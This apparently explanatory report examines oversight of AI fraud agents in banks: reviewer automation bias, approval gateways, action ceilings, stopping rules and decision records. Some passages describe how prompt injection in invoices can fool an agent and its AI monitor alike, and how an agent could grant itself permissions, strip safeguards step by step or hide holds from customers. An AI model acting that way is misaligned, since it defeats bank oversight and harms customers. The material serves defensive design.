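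Gaudeul and colleagues did their fieldwork in 2023 with conventional models, and lending decisions take longer than reviewing fraud alerts. Studies closer to financial crime are smaller and measure different outcomes. *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, a master's dissertation (Bagashvili, 2025), compared work with and without a language-model tool among 52 anti-money-laundering employees at a bank in Georgia. It measured their speed, accuracy, satisfaction and confidence. These measures can show whether a tool helps, but not whether staff notice its errors. The study's design is also unclear, because the abstract describes two randomly assigned groups while the statistical tests compare paired results.

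Reviewers in other fields have done fairly well with AI advice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people checking default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant doesn't respond to a claim. The assisted reviewers followed some incorrect recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes. They generally did better than unassisted reviewers or the assistant alone. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), crime analysts often checked the AI's suggestions against their traditional methods.

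Distrust can also be a more common error than overreliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants followed incorrect advice 9.0% of the time in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems that the system fails to flag.

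Differences in participants and tasks seem to explain some of the disagreement among studies of automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used crowd workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence, and these included all four studies that found no automation bias.

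That is good news for banks, whose reviewers are experts on their own task, but fraud review differs from these experiments in ways that could change the result in either direction. A fraud reviewer sees only part of the evidence, whereas a radiologist sees the whole mammogram, and a fraudster may have coached the customer she turns to for more information. She may not find out whether she was right for months, if ever, so she has little chance to learn how far to trust the system.

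The system's error rate also differs between the mammogram study and payment review. The radiologists received wrong suggestions in 30% of cases, while 86% of the stopped payments in the earlier base-rate example are genuine. Staff who mostly release genuine payments may come to distrust every alert. A bank should therefore test whether its reviewers dismiss correct alerts as well as whether they accept wrong ones, and not assume from the mammogram study that they agree with the system too much.

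### What this does to the false positives

The system in the base-rate example stopped 800 frauds and 4,995 genuine payments out of a million. Suppose staff review all of these stops, and uphold 95% of the ones that really are fraud. The result then depends on how many of the false positives they uphold:

| | Genuine payments still stopped | Frauds still stopped | Share of stops that are correct |
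|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 4,995 | 800 | 14% |
| Reviewers uphold 90% of false positives | About 4,500 | 760 | 14% |
| Reviewers uphold 30% of false positives | About 1,500 | 760 | 34% |

Either way, the bank pays for about 77 reviewers at six minutes a case. If a missed fraud costs 1 unit and a wrongful stop 0.1, as before, errors cost about 700 units without any review. The reviewers who uphold 90% of the false positives save only about 10 units, because they correct very few mistakes and release a few frauds. Those who uphold 30% save about 310. The calculation leaves out the harm to genuine customers while they wait, so it overstates the savings from both groups, especially for any team with a backlog.

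The percentages are illustrations, and the 90% is not a measured rate for fraud teams. A bank can find its own rate only if it knows which of the stopped payments were genuine.

### What makes reviewers agree

Time is the most obvious influence on how carefully reviewers check a decision. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research which found that people rely on automation more when its output is harder to verify. Calling a customer, finding out whether a roofing firm exists and reading three months of payments take longer than clicking "uphold". If managers set a target of two minutes a case, reviewers will tend to skip the checks most likely to reveal a mistake.

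How the bank displays the score also matters. A reviewer may mistake a score of 0.71 for a 71% chance of fraud, so the bank could instead show how often payments with that score are fraudulent. Workers in the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) were told that the AI's advice was right 85% of the time, partly so that they wouldn't lose trust in it after one error. A bank could similarly tell reviewers that six in seven payments in the queue turn out to be genuine, though that could tempt a tired reviewer to release everything.

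Older fraud systems gave reviewers a number and perhaps a list of reasons, while a decision agent can explain its decision in a paragraph. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals rated narrative explanations of suspicious activity above lists of features. Their ratings don't show whether the narratives helped them catch errors.

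*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluated an agent that investigated fraud cases and could depart from a classifier's verdict if it justified doing so in writing. The agent's coherent justifications created misplaced confidence and were not evidence of better judgement. The paper recommends that researchers measure reliance on a model's answer separately from reliance on its explanation.

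An explanation can mislead a reviewer even if every sentence in it is true. The agent suspected Anna's payee because the account was new and had received several large transfers from strangers, but those facts could also fit a roofer who has just started a business. If the agent never searched for the firm's registration, the reviewer won't find it in the case file. One remedy is to require evidence on both sides. The security-alert tool in *ContextBuddy* (2025) shows analysts evidence for and against each type of intrusion and leaves the conclusion to them.

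A reviewer may also weigh errors differently from the bank. Managers may hear about every scam she releases but never about the genuine payments she leaves on hold. If releasing a fraud is 50 times as bad for her as upholding a wrongful stop, she will release a payment only when she thinks the chance of fraud is below about 2%. The bank's ratio of ten to one implies a threshold of 9.1%, so she will hold many payments that the bank's policy would release. If she faces no penalty for a wrongful stop, her safest choice is to uphold every stop.

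Training in fairness may not overcome such incentives. Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The FSB's draft recommends performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. For a fraud team, that means counting both wrongful holds and missed frauds against a reviewer.

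### Testing the reviewers

A bank can measure automation bias by planting test cases in the review queue, much as Dratsch and colleagues planted wrong suggestions. The cases should be past payments with known outcomes, including genuine payments that the agent stopped for persuasive but mistaken reasons. The test cases must not trigger any action on a real account.

A reviewer who spends six minutes on each case gets through 75 a day. If 2% of them are test cases, she sees about 30 tests in a month of 20 working days. If she gets half of them right, the bank can estimate her true accuracy only to within about 18 percentage points, which is too imprecise for a decision about her job. Across 400 reviewers, however, the bank has 12,000 results a month, enough to tell whether the team does worse late at night or when the agent writes longer explanations. The tests take up the time of eight reviewers,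 and they stop working if staff learn to recognise them, for example because the account in a test closed last year.

In a blind second review, another person decides the same case without seeing the agent's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. Repeating 5% of the 30,000 daily cases takes 20 more reviewers. If the two people often disagree, at least one of them must be making many mistakes. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because a coached customer can deceive both. The second reviewer needs to be able to look for evidence outside the file, because the agent chose what went into it.

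*Beyond AI advice* (2026) supports keeping the judgements independent. It examined a method in which a person and an AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer and, if they disagree, a second person decides. On data from a deception-detection experiment, this method was about 7 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. Using the method on every case would be expensive. If the person and the agent disagreed on 40% of the 30,000 payments, the bank would need another 160 reviewers.

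A bank can hide the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion. This shows the bank how often the recommendation changes the reviewer's mind, and in which direction. But *ContextBuddy* cites research suggesting that delaying a recommendation can lead people to rely on it too little, particularly experienced analysts who already distrust AI. And reviewers who know that they only receive flagged payments already know that the agent rated each one as suspicious. Including some payments that the agent approved would make the first opinion more independent and let staff find some of the frauds it missed.

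A bank could also withhold the AI's advice only when the AI is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from over-reliance on AI overall but led them to miss more cases. If the same happened in a bank, reviewers would overturn more wrongful stops but release more scams, so the bank would need to track both.

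Each reviewer's override rate is the easiest of these measures to collect and to misread. The FSB's draft advises firms to investigate staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations. In the base-rate example, a perfect reviewer would overturn 86% of the stops, so an override rate of 10% would be alarming, though a manager might take it as proof that the agent works well. Comparisons between reviewers are fair only if the bank assigns cases at random, because someone who handles reported thefts should overturn fewer stops than someone who handles payments to new payees. Override rates also make a poor target, because staff can reach any rate by releasing payments at random.

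### The dispute over how much oversight to require

In its draft, the FSB described real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions as impractical once the use of agents grows, noting that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them. AI might have to do some of the monitoring, with the firm and its staff remaining accountable. The FSB also suggested that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees".

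The FSB (2026) lists more than 100 organisations and individuals that responded. They included JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, Visa and UK Finance, along with a much smaller number of public-interest groups such as Finance Watch and Better Markets.

The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large financial firms, asked the FSB to avoid wording that might require human oversight in all circumstances (GFMA, 2026). It argued that for lower-risk and internal uses, automated controls, alerts and comparisons with other models may work better than manual steps that add nothing. It wanted supervisors to judge oversight by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step formally exists. It also warned that approval before launch isn't enough for systems whose capabilities can change afterwards, and asked for more attention to monitoring them in use.

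Much of the argument for lighter oversight fits the evidence. A reviewer who upholds 90% of false positives adds a formal step but has very little effect, and a rule requiring one would cost a great deal and protect hardly anyone. But the argument doesn't cover most of what a decision agent does. GFMA itself contrasts lower-risk uses with those that affect customers, and freezing an account affects a customer.

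GFMA wants firms to decide for themselves what counts as high risk, taking into account the potential effect on customers. A bank that judged risk by its own possible losses would undervalue harm to its poorest customers, just as a cost matrix based on those losses does.

The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. CNA reports that the FSB now regards more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses, and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. As in the draft, the intensity of oversight depends on how material, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use is, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). Neither the draft nor the final report is binding.

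The FSB also dropped the comparison with synthetic employees, as GFMA had asked. GFMA wanted firms to concentrate on accountability and traceability. The FSB's new text gives a different reason, that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. An agent told to reduce complaints about holds might do so by not telling customers about them. A manager who supervised the agent like a new colleague might not think to check for that. The FSB adds, in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that agents' behaviour can also change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts.

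Approval triggers, the rules for which actions need a person's approval, make the workload more manageable. Suppose the bank's 30,000 daily cases consist of 27,000 short holds and 3,000 proposed freezes. If only the freezes need approval, 100 reviewers can spend 15 minutes on each, instead of 400 reviewers spending six minutes on every case. The bank could then check samples of the holds and watch their totals. Ordinary code should apply the triggers, because an agent that has misjudged a case may also misjudge whether it needs help. A bank may also set an action ceiling, a fixed limit on what the agent may do without approval, however confident it is. Neither triggers nor ceilings replace any legal right a customer has to human intervention.

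### Using one AI system to check another

An automated monitor can check every case, including the millions of payments that the agent approved. If the agent writes that the payee's account is nine days old, ordinary code can compare that with the opening date in the bank's records. A second language model could check whether the evidence supports the agent's conclusion, or flag that the agent never asked Anna what the payment was for. The FSB's draft also suggests monitoring which databases an agent opens, since an agent that reads more customer records than it needs may be exceeding its task.

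The main risk is that the monitor and the agent make the same mistakes. Suppose the monitor catches 70% of wrongful stops in testing. If its errors were unrelated to the agent's, it would reduce the 4,995 false positives to about 1,500. But suppose half of the 4,995 come from something the two systems share, such as the same supplier's model or the same faulty fraud flag. If the monitor misses all of these and catches 70% of the rest, about 3,250 remain. A bank that tested the monitor only on other kinds of mistake would still believe it catches 70%.

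A hidden instruction in an invoice could fool both the first agent and the AI monitor checking it in the same way. The monitor may also be swayed by other systems' conclusions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* gave medical imaging agents false findings, and their responses depended on the findings' supposed source. The study was a small pilot and its comparison of sources was not clean, but it suggests hiding the first agent's conclusion from the monitor, for the same reason a bank would hide it from a human reviewer.

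According to the FSB's draft, testing a model by comparing its output with another model's helps most when the other model uses different data or methods. For a fraud monitor, that could mean using a model from another supplier that works from the raw payment records instead of the agent's summary. More broadly, GFMA acknowledges that correlated model failures during market stress could threaten the financial system.

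Different suppliers can still train their models on similar data, so a bank should also have people check some cases where the agent and monitor agree. If the two agree on 25,000 of the 30,000 daily cases, checking a random 2% of those 25,000 takes about seven reviewers. They should investigate each case from the beginning, without seeing either system's conclusion.

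## Limits on what the agent may do, and how to stop it

Reviewers and monitors miss some of an agent's mistakes, so a bank also has to limit how much harm the agent can do before anyone notices. Banks have long used spending limits, second signatures and gradual software releases. The versions designed for AI agents are newer, and the published tests of them use simulated accounts, artificial scenarios or public software rather than a bank's live payments.

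### Permissions outside the model

It is safer to give an agent no direct means of freezing accounts than to write "never freeze an account without approval" in its instructions. A language model will usually follow that instruction, but it may misread it, or other text may lead the model to ignore it. In the safer design, the agent sends a request to a gateway, a separate program that holds the credentials for the payment system. The gateway acts only if a policy engine, ordinary code that applies written rules, permits the action.

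*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, by Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) at the software company SuperAgentX AI, proposes a sample rule for a bank's fraud agent. The agent may analyse a payment, calculate its fraud risk, place a temporary hold and alert the fraud team, provided the risk is high and the payment data has passed validation. It needs a fraud officer's approval to reject a payment or block an account.

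Suppose the agent concludes at 9:31 p.m. that a stranger controls Anna's account. Under this rule, a freeze would go through five steps:

1. The agent asks to block the account.
2. The gateway puts the request into a standard form: who is asking, for what action, on which account and in what circumstances.
3. The policy engine looks for matching rules. It can allow the request, deny it or require approval, and it denies anything that no rule permits. Here it requires a fraud officer's approval.
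4. The gateway suspends the request and sends it to the officer on duty. The agent may still hold the suspicious payment in the meantime.
5. If the officer approves, the gateway blocks the account and logs the action. If she rejects the request, it ends. If she doesn't answer in time, the bank's settings determine whether the request lapses or keeps waiting.

The sample rule is flawed because its conditions apply to every action in the first group, including calculating the fraud risk. The agent may therefore calculate a risk only after something else has rated it as high. If the agent supplies that rating itself, it can give itself permission to place holds. The rating should come from the bank's conventional fraud model.

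*AgentCap* (2026) describes a similar gateway, which refuses any action without a valid token from the policy engine. The engine checks the agent's stated purpose but doesn't treat it as proof of good behaviour, because the model wrote it. Each refusal also lowers the agent's trust score, so an agent that is refused repeatedly loses permissions.

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, joined banks and technology firms in publishing a framework that also calls for checking agents' actions before they take effect. The aim is to keep agents within preset limits when they act too fast for people to intervene, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) states that the framework is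 not regulatory guidance.

### Does the approval control anything?

An officer's decision protects Anna only if the software carries it out. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, using public workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating tasks. In four of the 59 workflows they could compare, the protected action went ahead after a person chose "Reject". Three didn't check the person's answer. The fourth followed its rejection branch but then recorded the status as approved.

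They also found the opposite failure in CrewAI, a framework for building agents, where 336 of 672 approved actions never happened because the software lost track of them after a pause. In a bank, this could leave Anna's account frozen after an officer had approved its release.

The language models themselves did better. Across three models, none of 300 rejected actions went ahead, and seven of 300 approved ones remained unfinished. A bank that tests only the model would therefore miss the most serious faults that Deng and colleagues found.

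An approval can also go out of date. In simulated bank transfers, a person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, but the transfer still went through in all four such runs. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 security advisories about three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, and in five, the facts had changed since the approval. The paper proposes checking the approval again at the moment the agent acts. If an officer approves a freeze at 9:40 that is due at 9:42, and Anna proves her identity at 9:41, the freeze should not go ahead.

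A bank can test its approvals by running each stored case twice, once with "Approve" and once with "Reject". It then needs to check what happened to a test account, because the message on the officer's screen isn't enough to confirm the result.

### Two ceilings, and why money is not enough

An agent can do a lot of damage by repeating an action it is allowed to take. Suppose a bank lets its agent hold any payment of up to €1,000 without approval, and a faulty update leads it to hold 20,000 payments of €200 each. Every hold is within the limit, but together they stop €4 million in payments.

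The bank therefore needs a second action ceiling, on the total value of payments the agent can hold within a time window. An hourly limit of €500,000 would stop the agent after 2,500 of these payments. At 50 holds a second, the agent would reach that limit in 50 seconds, probably before anyone at the bank had noticed a problem.

The window should cover the previous 60 minutes. If the count restarts on the hour, the agent can hold 2,500 payments just before ten o'clock and another 2,500 just after. All copies of the agent must also share one count, or ten copies could hold €5 million between them.

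The ceiling has to be high enough for the agent's normal work. The system in the base-rate example stops about 240 payments an hour if its bank handles a million a day. At an average of €400 each, that is roughly €97,000 an hour, so a ceiling of €100,000 would interrupt the agent on any busy evening. A ceiling of €500,000 leaves more room, but fraudsters could still use it up with thousands of odd-looking small payments before sending the large ones.

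Money is also a poor measure of harm. If each of the 2,500 holds lasts 15 minutes, customers wait 625 hours in total. Ten two-week freezes total 3,360 hours, more than five times as long, but use only €3,000 of the limit if each account contains €300. Freezing an empty account the day before payday would use none of the limit.

The bank can add limits that measure harm more directly. The figures here are only examples:

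| What the bank limits | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Customers affected | The agent may stop payments for at most 1,000 customers an hour | Thousands of small holds |
| Duration | A person must take over any hold after two hours | Holds that nobody is working on |
| Reversibility | An officer must approve any freeze or any report to a fraud consortium | Harm that the bank can't easily undo |

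Reversibility should mean that the customer can recover, not just that the bank can restore a setting. Software can lift an account freeze in a second, but if the freeze stopped a customer's rent payment, she may already have lost her flat.

The agent's approvals need limits too, because a faulty agent could release thousands of scam payments without placing any holds. For instance, the bank could cap the total amount the agent may release to any one new payee in a day across all customers.

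### Steps that look harmless one at a time

A rule applied to one request at a time can miss a harmful sequence. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of a customer who sends $4,800 to the same destination five times in a row. One such transfer is normal, but five may be a large sum split to stay below a reporting threshold.

Wang and colleagues track sequences with finite-state machines, simple programs that record how far a pattern has progressed. They typically limit a pattern to fewer than ten steps, partly so that people can audit it. In their example, the program raises an alarm if a manager hasn't approved a bank transfer within 60 seconds of the request. That wait is too long for an instant euro transfer.

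The bank has to decide whether to count steps by agent, by payee or both. Wang and colleagues keep a separate record for each agent. This could reveal an agent that closes an alert, marks a phone as recognised and then releases a payment, removing the safeguards one permitted step at a time. But it could miss the nine-day-old account in Anna's case, because different copies of the agent might have handled the four earlier transfers. To catch that pattern, the bank must also count transfers by payee.

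It should also count the agent's actions by customer. An agent that may not freeze Anna's account could hold every payment she makes, which would have much the same effect. A rule that sends a customer's third hold in a day to an officer would prevent this.

Sequence rules also produce false positives, such as when a customer pays a builder in five equal instalments. A match should therefore lead to a question or a short hold, not a freeze.

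Marín and Chaudhary propose letting automated controls tighten an agent's limits but never loosen them, so that an attacker can't gradually train the system to loosen them. In payments, though, tighter limits can also harm people. If a control wrongly tightens the limits every week, false positives will build up until a person intervenes. Wang and colleagues make the opposite choice, accepting an occasional missed violation to avoid halting legitimate work. Their only test used artificial scenarios, and Marín and Chaudhary have left measuring performance for later work.

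### Stopping when the model is unsure

The bank could also take a decision away from the agent when the model's output is uncertain. The obvious trigger is the fraud score, but Aldridge and Krawciw argue that fraudsters can learn to defeat it. Even if the bank never reveals the score, fraudsters can send payments of €200, €400 and €800 and see which go through. They can then design payments that the model rates as clearly safe, which won't set off the trigger.

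Aldridge and Krawciw would use a signal from inside the model, which the bank calculates before the model answers. One candidate is entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability across the possible answers. If the model gives "approve" and "hold" 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit, and if it gives them 99% and 1%, about 0.08 bits. Another is how far the payment lies from the typical payment in the validation data.

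The bank takes a payment away from the agent when

z < μ − kσ,

where z is the model's inner confidence about the payment, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that confidence on validated payments, and k determines how unusual a payment must be. Entropy and distance both rise as the model becomes less sure, so the bank has to reverse their signs before using them as z.

The choice of k largely determines the workload. If z follows a normal distribution, k = 3 diverts about 1,350 of every million ordinary payments, while k = 2 diverts about 22,750. If each diverted payment takes a person 15 minutes, a bank with a million ordinary payments a day would need about 50 people at k = 3 and more than 800 at k = 2.

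A diverted payment is either held or sent to a person. Aldridge and Krawciw reject automatic declines because they would bring back the false declines the agent was meant to reduce, and automatic approvals because they would defeat the purpose of the control. They call the rule a kill switch, but it diverts each payment separately and leaves the agent running. The bank could also monitor the share of payments diverted and stop the agent if that share rises sharply, for example from 0.1% to 1% within an hour.

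The evidence for the inner signal is thin. Aldridge and Krawciw rely on a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues. They say it found that a language model's inner confidence is informative about its accuracy, but that producing an answer biases the confidence the model states. Aldridge and Krawciw simulated their drift alarm but not this rule, so they have no results for it on fraud decisions.

The signal also has practical limits. When a scam payment looks entirely ordinary, the model may be both confident and wrong. Fraudsters can see which payments the bank holds and adjust the next ones, even though they can't see the signal itself. A bank that rents its language model may not get access to the internal values it needs.

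### Text that misleads the agent

A decision agent reads text that outsiders write, such as payment references, invoices and customers' replies. A fraudster can hide instructions in that text, as in the earlier invoice example. This technique is called indirect prompt injection. Marín and Chaudhary cite research that found it in over 73% of the AI deployments evaluated. That figure isn't specific to banks and doesn't show how often such an attack on a bank's agent would succeed.

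Controls outside the model still work when the model has been fooled. *AgentCap* tracks where each part of a request came from, so its gateway can allow a payment the user asked for but refuse a recipient an attacker planted in a document. A bank could similarly require that every account number and amount its agent uses come from the payment system, never from a reference field or an invoice.

Most permission rules restrict holds and freezes, but a fraudster usually wants an approval. An agent that approves a scam payment because of a misleading message may not break any rule. The bank could allow text from outside the bank to make a decision stricter but not more lenient. If the fraud model has marked Anna's payment for a hold, the agent would need evidence from the bank's own records to release it. The drawback is that Anna couldn't get the payment released just by truthfully explaining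 that she is paying a roofer.

### What happens to payments when the agent stops

Payments keep arriving after a ceiling or stopping rule stops the agent, so the bank needs a fallback. The table compares the options for an outage that covers 100,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent. Each missed fraud counts as 1 unit of loss, each wrongful stop as 0.1 and each short hold as 0.02. The simple rules are assumed to stop 40 of the frauds and 300 genuine payments.

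| Fallback | Frauds missed | Genuine payments affected | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the agent is working normally | 20 | 500 stopped | 70 |
| Approve everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 99,900 stopped | 9,990 |
| Hold everything for review | 0 at best | 99,900 delayed | About 2,000, plus staff |
| Return to simple rules | 60 | 300 stopped | 90 |

Approving every payment costs surprisingly little as long as fraudsters don't notice. If they do, and send ten times as many fraudulent payments, the cost rises to 1,000 units, compared with 630 under the simple rules.

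Declining every payment costs more than approving every payment unless at least one in eleven is fraudulent. Some German banks reportedly declined all PayPal debits in August 2025. If a bank declined all payments, its customers couldn't pay for food or a train home.

If the bank held everything, the review would take 25,000 hours at 15 minutes a case. Card payments and instant euro transfers can't wait for a review, and in the UK a broken agent isn't reasonable grounds for the bank to use the extra delay on Anna's payment.

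Simple rules are usually the best of the four because they work at the speed of a card payment and still stop some fraud. They need regular testing, since a rule that nobody has used for two years may depend on a data feed that no longer exists. The bank should also keep its conventional fraud model running separately from the agent, so that an agent failure doesn't take down the risk score too. Without a live score, a European bank can't use the low-risk exemption from strong authentication and would have to make many more identity checks.

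A bank can combine these fallbacks. It might approve small payments to familiar payees, hold large payments to new payees where the payment rail allows it, and impose no new freezes until the agent is working again.

Stopping the agent also affects payments it has already started handling. A sudden shutdown could leave Anna's payment on hold with nobody responsible for it. If the agent was sending a payment through a second processor, the bank might not know whether the first attempt had succeeded. Whoever stops the agent therefore needs a list of open holds, recent freezes and unconfirmed payments, and staff to take them over.

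Wang and colleagues warn that abrupt shutdowns can leave important tasks unfinished, and suggest four milder steps. The bank can monitor the agent more closely and add human checks, let it finish current tasks but start no new ones, take away some of its tools, or move it to an isolated environment where its commands have no real effect. A fraud agent without the power to hold and freeze could still gather evidence for staff.

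To stop an agent completely, the bank should cancel the agent's credentials at the gateway, because the model has to interpret a message telling it to stop and may not act on it correctly.

### Releasing a new agent in stages

A bank can first run a new agent silently beside the old system. The agent sees live payments and records what it would do, but the old system makes every decision. Staff then investigate the cases where the two disagree. A silent run would quickly expose an agent that would hold ten times as many payments as the old system. It can't show how well the agent questions customers, because the agent has no contact with them during the run.

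Next, the bank can let the agent decide for perhaps 1% of customers. If they make 10,000 payments a day, a rise in wrongful stops from 0.5% to 0.6% of genuine payments should show up in the totals within about five days. A rise in missed fraud takes longer to detect. At ten frauds a day, the bank needs about two weeks of payments to notice that the share it catches has fallen from 80% to 70%, and then has to wait for customers to report the frauds it missed.

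The bank should choose the first group of customers at random. If it starts with its own employees, it won't learn how the agent treats recent migrants or people with irregular incomes. It can also expand the agent's powers in stages, beginning with recommendations, then allowing short holds, and allowing freezes last, if at all.

The bank has to keep the old version ready in case it needs to roll back. Rolling back the software doesn't undo what the new agent did, so the bank also has to review the payments and accounts the new agent stopped, and remove any unsupported notes it left in payees' files, or the old version may act on them.

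Supervisors are beginning to ask for some of these controls. On 7 October 2026, MAS issued guidelines that expect financial institutions to apply testing, human oversight, monitoring and change management to their AI. Firms may phase them in between October 2027 and October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that firms should also take a system's autonomy into account when they assess its risk, and consider contingency plans for unexpected behaviour before they adopt another company's AI. The guidelines cover all forms of AI, and MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agents.

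## Records, responsibility and the customer's right to challenge

Suppose the agent requests a freeze on Anna's account at 9:31 on a Friday evening because it detects signs that a stranger controls the account. A fraud officer approves the request two minutes later. On Saturday morning, Anna's card fails in a supermarket, and she rings the bank to ask why. The bank can answer her only if it stored the information the agent had and the actions it took, and even then the law may limit what the bank can say.

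### What the decision record has to hold

A decision record contains the inputs, versions, tool calls and thresholds that the bank needs to explain and reconstruct a decision. For Anna's freeze, it might look like this:

| What the bank stores | In Anna's case | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence, with the time the agent saw it | A login from a new phone at 9:27 p.m. | What did the bank know when it acted? |
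| Each lookup and the exact reply | The phone company reported a new SIM card that afternoon | Was the evidence wrong? |
| Versions of the fraud model, language model, instructions and cost matrix | Instructions that the bank edited on Tuesday | Which system made the decision? |
| Thresholds and permission rules | Freeze above a 67% probability of fraud, with an officer's approval | How close was the decision? |
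| Messages between agents | A two-line summary of the login data | Did a fact get lost on the way? |
| The approval | The officer's name, what she saw and how long she looked | Did a person really decide? |
| The result | A freeze at 9:33 p.m. and a failed card payment on Saturday | What harm did the freeze do? |

The bank needs the exact replies because it can't repeat the lookups later. If Anna complains in January, the phone company may have corrected its records, and a payee's account that was nine days old in November will look well established.

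Decision records are cheap to store. If a bank handles a million payments a day, the system in the base-rate example stops 5,795 of them. At 200 kilobytes each, the records of those stops take up roughly 420 gigabytes a year. Recording every approved payment in the same detail would take about 73 terabytes a year, which a large bank can still afford. Data-protection law restricts record-keeping more than storage costs do, because it forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. In the UK, a customer can generally take a complaint to the ombudsman for up to six years after the event, sometimes longer, so the bank has a good reason to keep records of freezes for that long.

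Han treats the value of an explanation as the share of important steps that the record covers, multiplied by how faithfully the stated reasons reflect what drove the decision. If the record covers 90% of the steps and the reasons score 0.5 for faithfulness, the value is 0.45. If the agent's stated reasons have nothing to do with its decision, the value is zero, however long the record is.

Han also proves that a bank's record must, at minimum, distinguish between all the materially different ways the agent could have reached the same action. Unrelated material doesn't count towards this minimum, however much the bank keeps. If eight equally likely sets of findings could each have led to a freeze, the record must include the answers to three yes-or-no questions to show which set did.

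A bank can lose that information at every step in a chain of agents. Suppose five agents pass a case along, and the bank saves each handover 99% of the time. It then has a complete record for about 95% of cases. If it freezes 3,000 accounts a day, about 147 of those customers have a gap in their file.

### Replaying an old decision after a supplier's update

A bank can read a stored record to see what happened, but it has to rerun the system to test whether the stated reasons drove the decision. Han's four studies examine how such reruns can fail in credit, trading, money-laundering alerts and investment portfolios, but none covers blocked payments.

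To test suppliers' updates, Han wrote 32 financial cases and ran each one three times on each of four dated releases of Claude Opus, Anthropic's language model. The releases spanned 185 days, and the instructions stayed the same. The second release gave the same usual answer as the first in all 32 cases, but the third and fourth each matched the first in only 29 (90.6%). Every changed answer was more cautious, for instance advising against a purchase that the first release would have made. The cases that changed in the third release differed from those that changed in the fourth, so a bank couldn't tell from one update which old decisions the next would affect.

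Suppliers can also remove the settings that make a replay possible. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, and a seed fixes the sequence of random numbers. Han ran a small open model on a local computer and counted how often it gave each case's usual answer:

| Settings | One agent | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature at zero | 100% | 100% |
| Temperature not set, seed varied | 91.2% | 79.4% |
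| Neither set | 83.1% | 74.4% |

Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets the temperature to zero, and Anthropic never let customers choose a seed. Even with every available setting fixed, hosted models weren't perfectly repeatable. An older Claude model at temperature zero gave an unusual answer once in 320 runs. Opus 5 did so once in 960, when it referred a clear credit approval to a person and gave a plausible reason, a single late payment. Han presents these results only as proof that repeatability isn't guaranteed, because one odd answer from each model is too few to estimate a rate.

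### When the bank rearranges its agents

A bank's own changes to an agent, and not just its supplier's, can make old decisions impossible to reproduce. Han gave the same 32 cases to one agent and then to a chain of ten, using the same model at temperature zero. Each arrangement gave the same answers every time, but the two agreed on only 16 cases. If Anna's bank splits its fraud agent into a chain of specialists in March, it can't use the new arrangement to check a freeze from November.

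Matching answers don't prove that the agents followed the same process. With random settings restored, the ten agents' working text differed between runs in all 32 cases, but the final answer varied in only 25. In the other seven, some of the differences may be only in wording, so a bank would have to compare the facts the agents relied on to tell whether the process differed.

The stability of long chains was also misleading. Repeatability fell from 91.2% with one agent to 75.0% with five, then rose to 87.5% with forty. It rose partly because the forty-agent chain no longer distinguished between cases and escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, including some that a single agent had cleared.

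Han found the same thing in 32 real applications for home-equity credit. With fifty agents, one model denied 30 of the 32 and another referred 30 to a person. A single agent at temperature zero reproduced every answer and every word of its record. It approved all 32, including 12 that an older credit model had denied. A fraud agent that froze every account would pass a repeatability test too, so a bank also has to check that the agent treats different cases differently.

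These tests used small open models and forced the agents to choose a single verdict. Several things also changed as the chain grew, such as the number of calls and the amount of text. The tests show that the failures can happen, but not how often a bank should expect them.

### Conventional models have the problem too

The remaining study used a simple statistical model rather than a language model. Han trained it on 5,808 credit records, then retrained it on 7,745, including the original ones, without changing the code or thresholds. On 1,937 other applications, the two versions were almost equally accurate, but 23 decisions changed. All 23 applicants had scored within 0.0161 of a threshold.

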